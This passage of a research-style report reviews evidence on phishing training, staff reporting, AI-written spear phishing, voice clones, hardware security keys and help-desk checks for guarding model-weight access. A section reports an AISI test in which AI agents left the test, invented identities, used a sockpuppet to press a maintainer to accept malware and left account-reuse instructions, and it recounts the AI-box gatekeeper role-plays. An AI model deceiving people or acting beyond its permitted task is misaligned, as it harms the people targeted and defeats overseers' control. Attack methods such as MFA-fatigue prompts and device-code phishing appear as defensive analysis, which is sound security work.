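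The study had no untrained control group. The researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups to spread out the emails and stop colleagues from warning one another. All 30 groups had the same training programme.

Other changes during the year could therefore explain part of the drop. The company used 31 different emails. A fake notification from Jira, a project-tracking tool, fooled 36% of recipients, while two other emails fooled nobody. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so the timing of hiring also affected the results.

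The fall may still be partly real. The rate stayed near 4% in the autumn, after people had returned from holiday, and emails using different kinds of persuasion all became less effective at a similar pace. The lessons were also compulsory, so the study tested a stronger form of training than San Diego's. But without a control group, it can't establish how much of the 52% was due to the lessons.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once did not fail again, and treat this as evidence that immediate feedback works. Chance alone could produce that figure. Each employee received about ten emails, and the overall failure rate was 5.1%. If every employee had a 5.1% chance of failing on each email and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed at all would fail only once.

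One trial has tested compulsory training against a control group. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Before the phishing test, 6,023 of them watched videos and took a quiz, and 6,026 did the same and then practised on example emails. The other 462 were trained only after the test. The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and the untrained ones 9.8%.

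Despite its title, the study can't show that training has no effect. The control group had only 462 people, so the margin of error on the difference is nearly three percentage points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as San Diego's. The result does make a large benefit improbable. There was weak evidence that training helped against the hardest emails, but it depends on the small part of the control group that received them.

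Rozema and Davis measured difficulty with NIST's Phish Scale, which rates an email by how many visible clues it contains and how well its subject fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. A company can therefore report a lower click rate by sending easier tests. The scale may need revision because AI-written messages often lack the mistakes it counts as clues.

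### False reassurance and useful reminders

Embedded training may even do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment in which each of 14,733 employees at a large company received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half 3,087 times. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as entering credentials or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached document. The half with training did this 2,730 times, 27% more often than the other half.

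A survey after the experiment suggested one reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed that the page had blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey.

In the same experiment, a third of the staff saw a short warning at the top of the simulated emails, a third saw a detailed one, and a third saw none. Those with no warning performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for the short warning and 893 for the detailed one. This reduction of about two-thirds is far larger than any the controlled trials found for training. A warning appears when the person has to decide, so they don't have to remember a lesson from months before. But the company added these warnings only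 to simulated emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings that also appear on genuine messages would probably work less well.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial designed to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. Over about six weeks, 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland received three simulated phishing emails. After failing, some employees saw a training page. Others saw no lesson but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received neither.

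Among people who had failed at least once, 10 of 127 in the control group entered their details in all three tests, compared with 1 of 151 in the training group and 2 of 136 in the warning group. Training and the warning worked about equally well by this measure, but the warning was better at preventing repeated clicks. Sending the training material a day later worked just as well. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder and that the content of the lesson added little.

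Interviews with 25 of the employees supported this finding. Almost none had read the training page, and the few who had read it said they already knew what was on it. The employees described clicking through many emails without thinking about phishing. If inattention is the main problem, giving employees more information will not help much.

However, there were very few repeated failures. The trial also could not measure the effect of a reminder alone, because every group that received one also received a lesson or a threat. Compulsory lessons brought no significant gain for people who had failed twice, but there were too few such people for a firm conclusion.

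The two studies seem to disagree about whether embedded training helps, and the timing of the emails may explain why. In the later trial, employees received another test within weeks, while the reminder could still have been fresh. The earlier study spread its eight emails over 15 months. This explanation would fit the rapid fading that the Twente researchers found, although no trial has tested it by varying the interval. An employer that wanted the benefit to last would have to keep sending reminders, and staff might start to ignore them.

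### What a previous click says about the next one

Companies often track employees who repeatedly fail phishing tests and send them for more training. This makes sense if the failures come from a bad habit that a lesson could break, but less sense if some people are more likely to click because of their workload, job or temperament.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records from a large US research university. The records covered 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 employees in 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked.

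Lasting differences between people can create such a gap even if clicking doesn't change anyone's later behavior. If half of the staff click on 5% of emails, the other half click on 20%, and nobody changes, the people who clicked last time will come mostly from the second half. About 17% of them will click next time, compared with 12% of everyone else.

The researchers' method has three main steps:

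1. They paired each email with the next one that the same person received, and compared people who had clicked on the first with people who had not. After allowing for the difficulty of the second email, a previous click went with an increase of 11.6 percentage points.
2. They adjusted for each person's recent record. From past clicks, past reports and the time since the last test, they estimated how likely the person was to click on a given email. They then gave more weight to people who did something unexpected, such as a usually careful employee who clicked. This made those who clicked and those who didn't more alike in their histories, and reduced the increase to 9.8 points.
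3. They adjusted for lasting differences, using such things as the person's job, department and response to the very first test. With this adjustment alone, the increase was only 1.4 points. With both adjustments it was 7.1.

The last two figures differ because the calculation behind the 1.4 also accounts for each person's hidden tendency to click, which standard software can't combine with the weights from the second step. The 7.1 therefore probably still includes some lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues conclude that the true effect of a click lies between the two figures.

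They also say that lasting differences may explain 85–90% of the apparent effect, but that assumes the true value is at the lower limit. At the upper limit, the share is about 39%, so lasting differences clearly matter, but their exact share is uncertain.

A more familiar method, comparing each person with their own average, would have been badly misleading. It makes a click appear to reduce the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 points. This drop is a statistical illusion, because when someone has received only about ten emails, a single click noticeably raises their average, and their next result tends to look good by comparison. A company that analysed its records this way would wrongly conclude that its training worked very well.

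Everyone at the university who clicked also saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the click from that of the lesson. People who clicked might have done even worse afterwards without the lesson. But both limits are above zero, and the estimates should have been negative if a mistake followed by a lesson reliably made people safer.

The researchers suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is harmless. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten seconds. Pages that combined an emotional appeal with clear instructions to report seemed to remove the effect of a previous click almost entirely. But each page went with a particular email, and the emotional appeals followed only emails that played on curiosity, so the emails may have made the difference. The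 university would have needed to assign pages at random to find out.

A list of repeat clickers mainly helps an employer identify who will probably remain at risk. If one of them can approve access to model weights, limiting that person's permissions or adding protection that doesn't depend on their attention, such as a security key, would be safer than repeating the same lesson.

### What staff reporting achieves

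Even if not all staff can be relied on to refuse, they may still be valuable if some of them raise the alarm. Report rates vary widely. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, in which 16.8% of more than 50,000 Walmart employees reported a simulated phishing email and 7.2% clicked on it. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 5.6% reported and 12.5% clicked. The emails differed, so these figures don't show that Walmart's staff are more alert.

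The 15-month experiment gives the fullest account of how reporting works in practice. The company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and there would be a high probability of at least one report in the first five minutes. Based on their 10% figure, that probability is about 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

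Reporting speed matters because the attacker may succeed as quickly as someone reports the email. At the financial technology company, the median report came 21 minutes after the email. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 emails, and the report came first for nine. For those nine, the security team typically had about half an hour's warning before anyone clicked, so it would probably need an automatic system to remove the email in time. For the other eight, reporting could only limit the damage.

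The reports in the 15-month experiment were 68% accurate, but most of them were about the company's own simulated emails. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 were about harmless ones and 2,371 were about spam or unwanted newsletters. Only about 18% were about malicious emails.

This many false alarms were manageable because software checked the reports first. More than 21,000 employees had access to the button, but administrators had to decide only about 1.5 cases a day. Reports from the last five months of the experiment pointed to 252 large phishing campaigns by real attackers, with 28,830 emails in total. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months.

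It is less clear how an employer can get more people to report phishing emails. Rozema and Davis wrote in an early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%. In the full study, 9.9% of people given that training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Swiss company promised some employees a box of chocolates for a correct report, but this made no measurable difference. Several of the employees interviewed said that reporting was simply part of their job.

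Telling people that their report was correct may work better. In the 15-month experiment, employees who received this feedback went on to report more emails. But the feedback group included only people who had made at least one correct report, while the comparison group included some who had never made one, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks.

Computer skills seem to matter as well. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the simulated emails, while those who mainly used a single specialised program, such as shop staff, reported 8%. Engineers at an AI company might do better still, though Lain and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to companies of IT specialists.

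A phishing email is also more likely to be reported when more people receive it. If recipients decide independently, at Walmart's report rate, the chance that at least one of 20 people reports the email is about 97%. The chance falls to about 42% if the attacker writes only to the three administrators who control a decryption key.

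## When the caller is an AI

An attacker used to have to research three administrators and write three separate messages to fool them all. Language models can now do the research and writing automatically, and related systems can copy a colleague's voice or face. An attacker can therefore approach more people with a believable story and choose from more people to impersonate. In July 2026, an AI agent invented false identities during a test, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

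### Tailored phishing at low cost

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of phishing messages written by AI and by humans. They divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many in each group clicked on a link.

| Emails | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails (control group) | 12% |
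| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by an automated AI tool | 54% |
| Written by AI with a person's help | 56% |

The researchers describe the automated emails as 350% better than the control emails. That comparison mostly measures the value of tailoring, because the control emails were not written for their recipients. The comparison with human experts is more informative about AI, and there the two tied at 54%, but the trial was small. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for each result is roughly 35% to 72%, so the AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts.

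Matching an expert's click rate still helps attackers, because an AI can write many more tailored emails in a day than an expert can. If three administrators decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 32% at a 12% click rate and about 90% at a 54% click rate. These figures don't show how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

Sending highly personal deceptions to real inboxes raises ethical problems, so some newer studies, including *Engineered Persuasion* and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), show the emails to volunteers instead. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who gave their workplace, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o used this information to write up to eight phishing emails for each person.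 The emails had four levels of personalization, from using only the workplace to using every detail.

Each extra level of detail raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so three extra levels roughly doubled them. For example, if a fifth of people would open the link in the least personal email, about a third would open it in the most personal one.

Among those who did not choose to open the link, reporting fell and deletion rose as the emails became more personal. The drop in reporting may matter as much as the extra clicks. An administrator who deletes a tailored email is safe, but the security team never hears about it and can't warn the next target.

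Detail sometimes backfired. Participants grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request came through a channel their workplace would not use. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, whereas an outside attacker would have to find them and might get some wrong. Such facts may be easier to find for AI researchers than for most employees, since published papers and public code often show who works with whom on what.

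The participants also knew that every email was fake, and they only said what they would do. Hofling's nurses and the Twente surveys showed how far such answers can understate how often people actually comply. The differences between levels are therefore more informative than the share who said they would click. Francia and colleagues also didn't include any human-written emails, so their study can't show whether AI has since overtaken the experts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and attackers now have much stronger models.

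### Cloned voices and faces

Hofling's doctor and the false technicians who called tax officials and Twente researchers were strangers to the people they phoned. A caller with a cloned voice can pose as someone the gatekeeper knows.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each person. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Clones fooled listeners far more often than human soundalikes did. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median listener said so only 11% of the time.

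Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. A help desk could not safely screen callers this way. An agent who performed like these listeners and refused everyone who sounded artificial would let through 39% of clones and turn away a third of genuine callers. If one caller in 1,000 were a clone, only about one in 540 rejected callers would be an impostor, so agents would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

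The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners judged longer clips and unscripted ones more accurately. A real conversation might therefore expose a clone more often. But these listeners knew they were listening for AI voices, and half the clips were artificial. A help-desk agent has less reason to be suspicious.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that clones could sound as real as human voices, though not more so. They removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have narrowed the gap by making the human voices sound less natural. Their listeners rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones. This probably would not help a caller much, since claiming authority did not help the testers at Twente.

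These experiments used strangers' voices, and a manager who speaks to an engineer every day might notice an imitation good enough to fool the participants. But Lavan and colleagues collected their judgments in October 2024, and cloning has had two years to improve. The larger limitation is that nobody in either experiment had to decide whether to grant a request. The experiments therefore measured recognition rather than how often a gatekeeper would wrongly grant a request, and the tax-agency employees who doubted the caller but complied anyway show that the two can differ.

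A fraud at Arup, a British engineering company, shows what successful imitation can achieve. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but his doubts faded after he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Hong Kong police made the case public that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

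The police believed that the fraudsters had made the fake video in advance from existing footage, and that the employee had little real conversation with the people on the screen. If so, the fake did not need to answer questions. The deception worked partly because the employee relied on a call to settle his doubts about a message, and the same people had arranged both. The IRS employees who asked their managers had a similar problem.

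One known loss doesn't show how often calls from fake executives succeed. Nobody knows how many fail, because companies rarely announce that an employee hung up on one. The employee in the known case also controlled money, not model weights. But an approver at an AI company who meets colleagues mostly by video could face the same kind of call.

### Agents that deceive on their own initiative

In these cases a person chose the target and the aim. People considered whether an AI might persuade its own guard long before any system could try. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays called the AI-box experiment, an early source of the word "gatekeeper" in AI safety. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and talked by text with a volunteer, the gatekeeper, who could let it out or refuse. By Yudkowsky's account, the gatekeeper gave in three times out of five.

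The role-plays are weak evidence. Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts, so nobody else can check which arguments worked or whether they would work on another person. There were only five trials, and the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of three in five is 23% to 88%. The gatekeepers were volunteers who risked at most some money. Because a human played the AI, the results could not show what an AI system would do.

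A much better documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of a test in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents went outside the test and took 19 actions that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

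In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, a free network-scanning program on GitHub. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the program would give it control of a machine in the test. It needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Maintainers, who often get requests from strangers, make much the same decision as people who approve access to model weights.

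Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, publicly warned that the proposed change contained malware. Reuters (2026) reported that the agent replied through its first false account that the change was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to support that claim and press the maintainer to accept the change. The agent planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first so that it would look like independent feedback, according to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent also edited the suspicious code and emailed the project's developers under invented names.

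The maintainer refused the change and closed the request "for security reasons". Demir had meanwhile run the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and both checks supported the warning. But Demir told Reuters that the agent's replies had raised doubts about whether the accusation was fair.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance" rather than on a technical barrier. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is one decision, made after an outsider had publicly identified the malware. It doesn't show what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning, or how many other maintainers would have refused.

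The agent was also far more persistent than Twente's callers, who tried each person only once. The diagram Willison reproduces covers about 34 hours, during which the agent argued publicly, used another account to fake support and sent private email. Another agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

### How far the agent acted by itself

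AISI had set the agent a goal but never told it to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, however, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. AISI doesn't accept this as a full explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. The 19 actions ranged widely in seriousness, so this isn't the rate at which the model impersonated people. Most of them arose from a single sustained effort by one agent. They also occurred in one unusual test, so the percentage can't predict how often agents would deceive people in ordinary use.

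It is also unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in replays.

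These questions matter a great deal for judging the model, but less for the maintainer, who faced the same false identities whatever the agent believed. A criminal could also directly ask an agent to run this kind of campaign. The incident suggests that a capable model without its usual filters, such as a stolen one, can invent the people and their arguments.

### Which defences depend on spotting the fake

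Some defences get weaker as imitations improve. Staff who look for clumsy wording will miss more AI-written emails, and those who identify colleagues by voice or by face on a video call will accept more impostors. Checking that several people support a request is no safer, since one agent can control several accounts. Reporting also depends on people noticing that something is wrong, though they need not realise that an AI is involved. Demir, for example, thought the agent was human and still raised the alarm.

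Examining the code exposed the malware regardless of who had written it. An approver can similarly check a request for weights against records that the requester did not supply. With phishing-resistant authentication, the user has no code to enter on a fake login page, however well written the email is. Calling the supposed requester back on a number already on file works even against a perfect voice clone, because the call reaches the real person. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office after the money had gone.

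None of these checks requires the gatekeeper to tell a human from a machine, but they work only if the gatekeeper carries them out. An AI caller can invent an emergency, or a colleague who says the check is unnecessary, and keep up the pressure for hours. None of these experiments measured how often staff would skip the check under this pressure.

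## Hardware security keys and managed devices

A hardware security key is a small device, sold for as little as $20 in 2018, that people plug into a computer and touch to log in. The browser and the key automatically check the site's address, so the user doesn't have to judge whether a login page is genuine. Passkeys use the same cryptography, but many people keep them on a phone or laptop instead of a separate device.

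A hardware security key protects a gatekeeper's account, but a gatekeeper who logs in with one can still grant an impostor's request.

### Why a deceived user has nothing to pass on

A login with a key works as follows:

1. When someone enrols a key at a site, the key creates two linked numbers for that site alone. The private number never leaves the key, and the site stores the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a random number that it will accept only once.
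3. The browser gives the key this challenge and the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. When the user touches the key, it uses the private number to sign the challenge and the address together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public number and confirms that the address is its own.

If an employee opens a convincing copy of the company's login page, types a password and touches the key, the key produces no usable signature because it has no private number for the false page's address. Forwarding a challenge from the genuine site doesn't help the attacker, because the address still doesn't match. The employee also can't read the private number out to a caller, because they never see it.

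A password works for anyone who has it. A code sent by text or generated by an app expires quickly, but an attacker can use it before then. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2022) analysed a fake login page that instantly forwarded whatever a victim typed, including the code, to the attacker.

An approval prompt asks the user to confirm a login on their phone, so there is no code to steal. But an attacker who has the password can trigger the prompt repeatedly, as happened in the 2022 breach of Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device, though RAND's account of the breach begins with spearphishing. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. From there the attacker reached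 other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in several internal tools.

Uber didn't say how many requests the contractor received. If someone has a 5% chance of accepting any one request and the decisions are independent, 20 requests give the attacker a 64% chance of getting in. The real chance may be higher, because people get tired of refusing. A hardware key prevents this attack because it works only with a computer that it is plugged into or held next to, so an attacker elsewhere can't use it to send the contractor requests.

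### Google's measurements

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often attackers got past each kind of login challenge, a request for extra proof of identity. It used records of challenges that Google issued during attempts to hijack accounts between February and May 2018: 300,000 to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers, who had gone after 214 accounts.

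The table shows the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass, with the published 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Extra proof requested | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of last login | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | Too few cases |
| Texted code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
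| Approval prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | 2 of 2 blocked |

Prompts did better than texted codes, probably because Google's prompts showed the type and location of the device trying to log in, while a text message showed only the code.

Each percentage applies to a single challenge, and targeted attackers often faced several. If an attacker gets three independent chances, a 76% block rate leaves a 56% chance of at least one success, and a 90% block rate leaves 27%. The study also counted a challenge as blocked when the attacker gave up or chose another kind of proof. Phishers chose another kind of proof for 45% of approval prompts, so the rates partly measure what attackers were willing to try.

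Keys stopped every attack in the sample, but there were very few such attacks. A margin of error of 28 points implies only about 12 phishing challenges. Even if attackers failed all 12, their true success rate could be as high as 24% by Wilson's method. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), who both worked on the study, reported in Google's announcement of it, *New research*, that nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but they didn't say how many such users there were. Users had chosen their own protection, so those with keys may have been more careful to begin with.

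Google's experience with keys covers far more people, its staff of more than 85,000. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since early 2017, when it began requiring keys instead of one-time codes. That is an impressive record over about a year and a half, but Google gave no figure for earlier takeovers, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Sophos' *Google hasn't suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) pointed out that the claim doesn't rule out phishing that stopped short of a takeover.

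### Twilio and Cloudflare

In July 2022, attackers sent text messages to employees of Twilio, a communications company, and Cloudflare. The messages linked to copies of each company's staff login page.

Some Twilio employees entered their credentials in response to phishing messages, and the attackers used those credentials to open internal tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) counts 209 customers, out of more than 270,000, whose accounts were affected. The last unauthorized activity was on 9 August, several weeks after the messages went out. Twilio then gave security keys to all its employees.

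At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received phishing messages and three entered their passwords, a failure rate of at most about 4%. The attackers tried to log in with those passwords but failed because every Cloudflare application also required a hardware key.

Cloudflare's records show correct passwords followed by a failed second check, which is good evidence that the key requirement stopped these particular logins. Cloudflare's other defences were fast but might not have been enough on their own. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and the security team had blocked the false page on company devices two minutes later. The team finished resetting the stolen passwords about 48 minutes after the first message, but an attacker with a freshly typed code would have needed far less time to log in.

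The comparison with Twilio is much weaker evidence. The two companies differed in more than their keys, and Twilio may have faced a more persistent attack. Twilio reported hundreds of messages, while Cloudflare reported just over 100, including those to employees' relatives, and no second wave. *Detecting Scatter Swine*, an analysis of the attackers by the login provider Okta, says that the group often hit the same organisation with several false sites within hours. Twilio's report also doesn't say exactly which second check its employees were using. The attackers would probably have got into Cloudflare if its staff had used codes instead of keys, but the difference in damage between the two companies doesn't measure how much the keys helped.

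The Cloudflare case also doesn't give a useful failure rate, because only three stolen passwords tested the key requirement. Cloudflare sells security products and praises several of them in its account, and companies are more likely to publicise attacks they defeated. Still, the outcome is what one would expect from the cryptography, so it deserves more weight than three attempts would on their own.

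### Managed devices and approved networks

Logging in with a hardware security key confirms that the right person's key is present at the right site, but not that the computer is safe. Many companies therefore also require a managed device, a computer that the company configures and monitors. The login system recognises the device by a cryptographic certificate stored on it and refuses other computers. A company can also limit access to approved network locations, such as its offices and private network.

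These rules can stop some attacks even after a person has made a mistake. Uber's attacker had a valid password, and someone had accepted the login prompt, but the attacker presumably didn't have a company computer, so a strict device rule would probably have stopped the login. Repeating the device checks after login can also prevent an attacker from using a stolen session on their own machine.

Network rules could have hindered a large phone scam campaign in 2025. According to Google's *The Cost of a Call* (2025), callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to connect an unauthorized data-export program to their company's account with Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. The employees approved the program on Salesforce's real site, so a security key's address check would have passed. The attackers then collected the data through commercial VPNs and the anonymity network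 Tor, which hide a connection's origin. Google advises companies to refuse logins and program approvals from outside their own networks and to let only a few administrators approve new programs.

In June 2025 attackers took business contact details from one of Google's own Salesforce databases in a similar attack. Google didn't explain exactly how they got in. The incident shows that a company with years of experience with security keys can still lose data in this kind of campaign. It doesn't contradict Google's 2018 statement, because attackers can take data through a connected program without taking over an employee's account.

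An attacker who controls an employee's managed computer, as CISA's red team did in 2022, connects from an approved machine on an approved network, so device and network rules do little to stop them. Unlike training, these rules also haven't been tested in trials, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how attacks work.

### How attackers have adapted

Almost all attacks on accounts are still crude. The security company SOCRadar, summarising Microsoft's data from early 2025, reports that more than 97% were attempts to guess passwords. Session theft by malware, pages that relay a login, deceptive requests to approve a program and attacks on the second check made up less than 3%. These figures count attempts, and guessing takes almost no effort, so they are weak evidence of how successful intruders get in. A company that requires keys everywhere makes guessed passwords useless, so its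 attackers have to use the rarer methods.

Actual intrusions show a different pattern. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, describes how the intrusions Mandiant investigated began. Email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and stolen credentials fell from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. Voice phishing reached 11% in 2025, second only to software flaws at 32%. In attacks on cloud systems, which matter more for rented compute, voice phishing was the most common first step at 23%, according to SecurityWeek.

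Mandiant had started counting live conversation separately from email, which may account for part of the change. Its clients are also not a random sample of companies. Cisco Talos, another incident-response team, found that attackers got in through some kind of phishing in more than a third of its early 2026 cases where the entry point was known. None of these figures measures how many victims used security keys, or how often an attacker got around one.

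### Stolen sessions

After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from one click to the next. Someone who copies the token can often use the account without a password or key. Kutscher (2026) writes in an introduction to the Mandiant report that attackers now collect long-lived tokens and session cookies, among other things, to get past standard defences.

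Some attackers steal the token with a page that relays a real login as it happens. Daily Security Review's *Microsoft* describes one such campaign in 2026 that reached 35,000 users in 26 countries. A key stops the relay page for the same reason that it stops a simple copy. But the key can't protect a token from malware already on the employee's computer, which is one reason to combine keys with managed devices and short sessions.

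Device-code phishing doesn't need a fake page. Some services let people connect a device that is hard to type on, such as a television, by entering a short code on the genuine site. An attacker can start such a connection and persuade an employee to complete it. Even if the employee uses a security key correctly, the attacker's device receives the session. In early 2026, Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* described this method as emerging and not yet as widespread as other phishing. By September, according to Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), a criminal service that offered it had become one of the leading phishing platforms, and Microsoft and its partners had disrupted it. Companies that don't need this kind of login can switch it off.

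### Weaker fallback logins

A security key gives much less protection if the site also accepts a texted code, because an attacker can choose that option instead. This may be why Thomas and Moscicki limited their claim to people who used security keys exclusively.

Companies keep other ways to log in because people lose their keys or leave them at home. In ordinary two-step logins, Doerfler and colleagues found that legitimate users passed 67% of security-key challenges and 82% of texted-code challenges. Nearly everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so most of the failures came from users who gave up or switched to another method. A company that removes the alternatives needs to give people spare keys, or those without their key will ask the help desk to let them in.

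Microsoft is withdrawing some weaker login options. Pomaranski's *Can passkeys be phished?* reports that passkeys became the default for Microsoft's business login system on 1 September 2026, and that Microsoft will stop delivering texted and spoken codes itself on 1 February 2027. Organisations can keep those codes if they arrange their own telephone provider.

### Enrolling the attacker's key

An attacker who gets into an account once may be able to add their own passkey. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a phishing kit that does this automatically. The attacker then keeps access even after the security team changes the password and ends all open sessions, so the team also has to check which login methods are on the account.

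The move to passkeys has given attackers a new pretext. Microsoft (2026) reported intrusions since May 2026 in which attackers added their own login methods to employees' accounts, then downloaded files and email in bulk. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) explains that the attackers called or texted employees on their personal phones, posed as the IT help desk and told them to update their passkey at once to avoid losing access. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* notes that the story was well timed, because Microsoft had just begun letting administrators send staff genuine reminders to enrol. Okta hadn't itself observed any compromised Microsoft accounts, and Microsoft didn't say how many victims there were.

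In these attacks, the attacker typically deceives an employee who can still log in by a weaker method, then uses that login to enrol a strong one, without breaking the cryptography. A company can make this much harder by requiring an existing key and a managed device to add another key. That rule can't cover a new employee's first key, or a replacement for someone who has lost all their keys. In those cases, a person has to decide whether the requester is who they claim to be.

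## Checking who is asking: help desks, call-backs and fixed questions

An employee who has lost every security key has to convince a help desk agent of their identity before enrolling a new one. The agent can rely on how the caller sounds and what they seem to know, or follow a procedure that leaves less to judgement.

### What counts as a verification ritual

A verification ritual is a fixed set of steps for confirming who is asking. The company chooses the steps before any request arrives, and the help-desk agent follows them for every caller. If a caller fails any step, the agent must not help, even if the caller seems genuine. The agent may also refuse a caller who passes every step but seems suspicious.

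Recognising a colleague's voice is not a ritual, because the result depends on the agent's impression, and a cloned voice can produce the same impression. Knowing personal facts is not a ritual either, because a caller who gives the right date of birth has shown only that they know it. A company can make such a question part of a ritual by having agents ask it every time, but that doesn't make the answer harder for an attacker to find.

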